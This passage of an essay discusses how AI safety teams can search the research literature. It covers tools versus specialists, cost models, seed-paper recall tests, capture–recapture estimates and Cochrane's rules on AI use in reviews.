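To address the imbalance, Demski proposed deliberately making models more useful for safety research than for capability research. Safety researchers would be paired with engineers who build tools for them, and the researchers would test each version and explain what was wrong. Demski wanted these researchers to have their own approach to alignment, because a group whose only plan is to use AI to speed up alignment research could easily lose sight of what it is trying to speed up.

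Demski also favoured tools that work with a researcher over ones that take a request and deliver a report. In one example, Demski's brother told Bing's chatbot that he was thinking of making a role-playing game, and it gave generic advice when it should have first asked what kind of game he had in mind, as a librarian would in a reference interview.

Some people objected that an AI system good enough to do original alignment theory would already be dangerous. Demski replied that people might have said the same about programming a few years earlier. He thought models could become more helpful to safety researchers without becoming much more capable in other ways. Help with literature is a good candidate for this, because finding an old paper requires much less ability than writing a new one.

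A more practical objection is that a program for finding and comparing alignment papers can usually do the same for papers on making models more powerful. Elicit, for example, had alignment among its original aims but ended up serving a general audience.

A tool's spread to capability researchers does not necessarily cancel its benefit. In the earlier example, safety research was going to be two years late. A tool that sped up only safety research by a factor of 1.11 would reduce the delay to about 0.8 years. If it sped up capability research by the same factor, the delay would be 1.8 years, still slightly less than before. The tool would make things worse only if it sped up capability research by a factor of more than about 1.14. By this measure, a shared tool does little good or harm, and most of the benefit comes from whatever capability researchers can't use or don't want.

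AI companies can also pay for their own research tools, so a small safety group might not slow them down much by declining to build one. The group's work would speed companies up more if it discovered a better way to build research agents in general, since a company could copy the method and run it with far more computing power.

A tool's document collection is less likely to help capabilities research. Readers of Demski's essay described the AI Safety Chatbot, which answered questions using posts from the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the EA Forum, arXiv papers, and other sources. It ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and its developers expected it to be useful mainly for finding existing knowledge. Anyone can now use a far better model with such a collection. The forum posts are harder to replace, and someone has to keep adding new ones.

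## How should a safety team divide the work between specialists and tools?

A safety team can usually have an AI tool run the first search, bring in a specialist when missing a paper would have serious consequences, and let its own researchers decide which papers matter.

A small comparison at a hospital in South Carolina supports separating the search from the choice of papers. *Evaluation of literature searching and article selection skills* (Jones, Brennan and Davis, 2020) describes how two librarians and an expert in appraising medical studies worked separately on the same ten clinical questions. The librarians' combined searches found 88% of the articles the team eventually used, compared with 73% for the expert. The expert was better at choosing articles, scoring 74%, compared with 62% for the experienced librarian and 48% for the new one. Afterwards, the librarians did all the searching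 and the expert did all the choosing.

Both gaps may be overstated. The search comparison was between two people and one, and the experienced librarian alone found 75%, barely more than the expert. The expert also decided which articles went into the final summaries, which gave her an advantage in the scores for choosing articles. But the experienced librarian had trained the expert in searching, so most researchers would probably search less well than she did.

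### Four common jobs

| Job | Recall needed | Cost of an error | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check for prior work | High for papers reporting the same experiment, low for the rest | Months of duplicated work | A tool, plus a specialist before a long project |
| Entering a new subfield | About 20%, if they are the right papers | Weeks spent on a weak idea or with the wrong vocabulary | A tool, plus a researcher who knows the subfield |
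| Full review | About 95% | A biased conclusion that other people repeat | A specialist and tools |
| Weekly monitoring | Moderate | Usually a delay of a few weeks | A tool, plus one person who filters for everyone |

In a quick check for prior work, the researcher should search several times using different names for the same idea, because an irrelevant result takes only a few minutes to read and rule out. Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), guidance that Cochrane recommends to its authors, accepts search agents such as Undermind, Elicit and Asta for getting an early sense of the literature but advises against using them for formal evidence retrieval. A quick check is informal, but a team may commit half a year of work because the check found nothing, so a long project justifies a second search by a person.

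A researcher entering a new subfield needs a few good papers and the terms the subfield uses. James Thomas of the EPPI Centre, a London group that develops review methods, says in *Evaluating new LLM based tools* that search and extraction tools may be useful for some purposes, but that synthesis across documents needs careful checking. A newcomer can't do much of that checking, but could have a tool collect surveys and candidate papers, then ask someone in the subfield which to read first. A specialist would help most by keeping a list of equivalent terms, such as "polysemanticity" and "entanglement", for newcomers.

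A full review needs a specialist to run the search and ideally a second one to check it. *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools* (Wills, 2026) lists peer review as one of the steps of a comprehensive search. Tools can do more of the screening and extraction, where people also make many mistakes. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract for reviews contain errors, most of them minor.

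Flemyng et al. (2025) put the risk that a person screening abstracts alone will wrongly exclude a relevant study at 13%, and suggest AI as a second screener for rapid reviews. Suppose the AI misses 19% of relevant papers, as AgentSLR did when it did all the screening, and the team keeps every paper that either screener accepts. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss 0.13 × 0.19, or about 2.5%, of relevant papers. But the AI may be more likely to miss papers that the person misses, so the true figure would lie between 2.5% and 13%.

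Weekly monitoring can tolerate lower recall, because an important paper missed one week will often turn up later in someone else's references. Irrelevant papers are a bigger problem, since people have to reject new ones every week. If 20 researchers each spend 50 minutes a week going through the same 100 abstracts, that takes almost 17 hours in total. One person could do it for everyone in 50 minutes, although the whole group would then miss whatever that person missed. Cochrane's Evidence Pipeline uses a similar arrangement on a larger scale, with software picking out possible studies and a crowd of people verifying them.

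### What each option costs

The cost of a search includes people's time, the price of any tool, and the expected loss from a paper that the search misses. For a check for prior work:

cost = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + T + q(1 − R)L

The first three terms are the hours (h) of the researcher, the specialist and the person who checks the tool's results, each multiplied by that person's hourly cost (w). T is the price of the tool. The last term is the chance that an earlier paper makes the project pointless (q), times the chance that the search misses that paper (1 − R), times the resulting loss (L).

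In the earlier example, a researcher is about to start a 26-week project. The researcher's time costs $100 an hour, and a specialist's or checker's time costs $50 an hour. The project will take 1,040 hours, so duplicating existing work would waste $104,000. The specialist needs 12 hours, about as long as the librarians surveyed by Bullers and colleagues spent on the interview and developing the search. A checker needs three hours to go through the tool's results, and the tool costs $20. In every option with a search, the researcher spends an hour explaining the question and reading the results. The chances of finding the paper are guesses.

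| Option | Cost of the search | Chance of finding the paper | Total if q = 1% | Total if q = 5% | Total if q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | $0 | 0% | $1,040 | $5,200 | $20,800 |
| Tool and checker | $270 | 60% | **$686** | $2,350 | $8,590 |
| Specialist | $700 | 70% | $1,012 | $2,260 | $6,940 |
| Both | $870 | 80% | $1,078 | **$1,910** | **$5,030** |

The cheapest option depends on q, the chance that the paper exists. If q is below about 2.9%, the tool alone is cheapest. Above that, adding the specialist is worthwhile. At 5%, doubling the tool's price or the checker's hours would not change the choice. Doubling the specialist's pay would narrowly favour the tool alone, but a group is surer of what it pays people than of q, which it has to guess. It could improve the guess by counting how many of its last 20 or 30 projects overlapped with earlier work.

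The size of the project matters in the same way. For a two-week project worth $8,000, with q at 5%, using the tool would bring the total to $430, slightly more than the $400 expected loss from not searching. Running the tool before deciding whether to call the specialist would save little, because at 5% the tool finds nothing 97% of the time.

The other doubtful number is how much a specialist raises the chance of finding the paper. The increase is 20 percentage points in the table, and at 5% it has to be at least 12 points to be worth the money. A team can estimate the increase from its own searches.

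### Seed papers

The simplest test of a search is whether it finds papers that the team already knows are relevant. Librarians call these seed or benchmark papers. Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, recommend collecting them before designing the search, from colleagues, earlier reviews and reference lists, and avoiding the databases that the team plans to search. The next step is to look up each seed in the database. If a seed isn't there, no choice of words will find it, and the team needs another source. The share of the remaining seeds that the search finds is its relative recall:

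relative recall = seeds found / seeds in the database

Suppose a team has 20 seeds on sycophancy and its search finds 17, a relative recall of 85%. The team would read the three missed papers to see which words they use. If one uses "complacency", the team can add that term to the search. It should then test the new search on seeds it held back, because a search adjusted to find certain papers will find them. The same test works for a deep research agent, provided nobody shows it the seeds first.

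Twenty seeds give only a rough estimate of recall. Even if they were a random sample of the relevant papers, finding 17 of the 20 would be consistent with a true recall from 62% to 97%. Seeds are also rarely random, because people tend to list famous papers, which are the easiest to find. An alignment team should include among its seeds some forum posts, some little-cited papers and some older work that uses different vocabulary.

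Few reviewers report such a test. Lagisz and colleagues looked at 100 systematic reviews from many fields and 100 Cochrane protocols, all from 2022, and found one mention in each group.

### Capture–recapture

A team can test a search by checking whether it finds seed papers, which are relevant papers the team already knows. Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many papers both missed. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

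Suppose two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ relevant papers, with m in common. The second search found m of the first search's n₁ papers, so its recall is about m/n₁. Its recall is also n₂/N, where N is the unknown total. Setting the two equal gives:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If a specialist finds 40 papers on sycophancy, a tool finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. Together they have found 46, so about four are missing. The specialist's recall is about 80% and the tool's is about 60%. Adding the specialist to the tool raises recall from about 60% to 92%, and this kind of gain is a necessary input to the cost model.

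The method works well when relevance is a matter of fact. In *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) searched a single journal for randomised trials, once through a database and once by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials and that the two searches together had missed two (95% confidence interval 0 to 6).

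The formula gives a much more worrying result for the UK comparison of reviews with and without AI. The two shortlists had 20 and 22 studies, with four in common, which suggests a total of 20 × 22 / 4, or 110. Together they contained 38 different studies, so the researchers would have missed 72.

Such a small overlap makes the estimate very uncertain. Spoor and colleagues recommend a corrected formula for small samples:

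N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives about 96 studies, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 155. The lower end is less than the 38 the researchers already had.

A more serious problem is that the shortlists depend on what the researchers chose, as well as what they found. Suppose there were only 50 relevant studies and both researchers found all of them. Each then picked about 20, but they agreed on only four because one cared more about robots and the other about management. The formula would still give 110 instead of 50. Egan and colleagues attribute the small overlap partly to this kind of judgement and partly to differences between the search tools. For the same query, the first pages of results from Google Scholar and Elicit had no papers in common.

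Searches can also be too similar. If two tools use the same index, both will miss the forum posts it leaves out. Their lists will overlap heavily, and the formula will give a total that is too low. More complex statistical models can correct for some of this, but the estimate then depends on the model chosen. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a review for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another 127.

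A team using the method should therefore run the two searches on different sources, then have one person apply the same written criteria to all the results. The team should base the calculation on every paper that meets the criteria, before anyone selects the ones they prefer.

### Checking a random sample

A team can check a large amount of a tool's work by examining a random sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% shows that when a sample of n items contains no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. If 100 randomly chosen values from an extraction table are all correct, the error rate is probably below 3%. One error in the 100 would raise this limit to about 4.7%. The sample has to come from the whole table, because the first 100 rows may cover only a few papers.

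The same check is less reassuring for papers that a tool has rejected. Suppose a tool screens 2,040 papers and accepts 40, all of them relevant. Someone reads 150 of the 2,000 rejected papers and finds nothing relevant. The share of relevant papers among the rejects is then probably below 2%, but 2% of 2,000 is 40, so the tool could have missed as many relevant papers as it found, which would be a recall of 50%.

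*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) gives a method that takes the size of the pile into account. The team chooses a target recall and a level of confidence, then samples the unread papers until it can rule out a recall below the target. In the example, showing with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80% would mean reading about 480 papers, if none of them were relevant. A target of 95% would mean reading about 1,260. On real reviews, the method saved an average of only 17% of the screening work, because the team has to read more papers to be fairly sure that little is missing.

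An alignment team doing background reading can usually accept less certainty. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* accepts that people doing rapid reviews may stop for practical reasons, but says they should explain why and assess the risk of having missed papers. Checking a sample of rejected papers can't reveal papers that the search never returned, so a team still needs the seeds.

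### Current rules on AI in reviews

Cochrane and three similar organisations published a joint position on AI in October 2025. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't make their review less rigorous, and they remain responsible for the result (Flemyng et al.). They must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a study qualifies, but generally don't have to report help with spelling and grammar. Cochrane (2026) has since added a heading to all its reviews for disclosing AI use.

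The RAISE guidance from March 2026 addresses each task separately. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng explains that authors using any tool built on a language model must either have people verify its output or test the tool within their own review. Flemyng adds that there is no agreed standard for acceptable performance.

Cochrane therefore had to set its own limits for CESAR, its trial of AI tools. It will drop a tool that finds less than 80% of the relevant papers in screening or makes major errors in more than 3% of extracted data. It will also drop a screening tool once the results rule out a recall of 95%. The 3% limit is close to the rate for people working alone, who made major errors in 2.7% of items in Gartlehner and colleagues' study.

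Alignment has no comparable rules. A small group could adopt the most useful parts as a one-page policy that requires every review to include the tool's name and the date, who checked the tool's output and how, and which seed papers it missed.

### Who employs literature specialists

In medical reviewing, specialists are common where standards are strict. Lagisz and colleagues found that 78% of the Cochrane protocols mentioned an information specialist, compared with 16% of the reviews from other sources. Some groups also separate searching from writing. In York Health Economics Consortium's *From CD-ROMs to AI*, the information specialist Julie Glanville recalls newsletters sent to tens of thousands of British health workers in the 1990s. A review team gathered the evidence on each topic, and writers then made it readable. People who distill alignment research usually have to do both the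 searching and the writing.

Small (2026), in *Microsoft Closes Its Physical Libraries for AI-Powered ‘Skilling Hubs’*, reports that Microsoft closed its employee libraries in Redmond, Hyderabad, Beijing and Dublin in January 2026 and cancelled some subscriptions. A company spokesperson told GeekWire that Microsoft was changing its library "locations and services" to support how employees learn (*Microsoft campus library closes in broader shift to AI-powered digital learning experiences*).

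Microsoft's library cuts show what the company wants to pay for, not that AI can replace a literature specialist. The reports mostly concern books, rooms and news subscriptions, and don't compare the quality of research before and after the cuts. A company that also cancelled its scientific journals could make its AI tools worse, since Codex found roughly twice as many articles with a library login in the Spanish plume test. Universities may instead be adding librarians. UC Riverside's job advertisement *AI Research Librarian* sought two people to help staff and students use AI tools in research.

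There is little sign of literature specialist jobs at AI companies or safety institutes, where researchers seem to follow the literature themselves. A 2026 advertisement for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* at the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety body, lists "staying abreast of the literature" among a research scientist's own duties. Despite its title, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Search* job was to improve how Claude finds and uses information, rather than to search the literature for researchers.

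A single group may rarely have enough work for a full-time specialist. If 20 researchers each started two long projects a year, a 12-hour literature search for each project would take 480 hours. Monitoring the field for seven hours a week, as Rohin Shah did for the Alignment Newsletter, would add about 350. The total of about 830 hours is less than half of a 2,000-hour working year, so two groups of this size could share one specialist.
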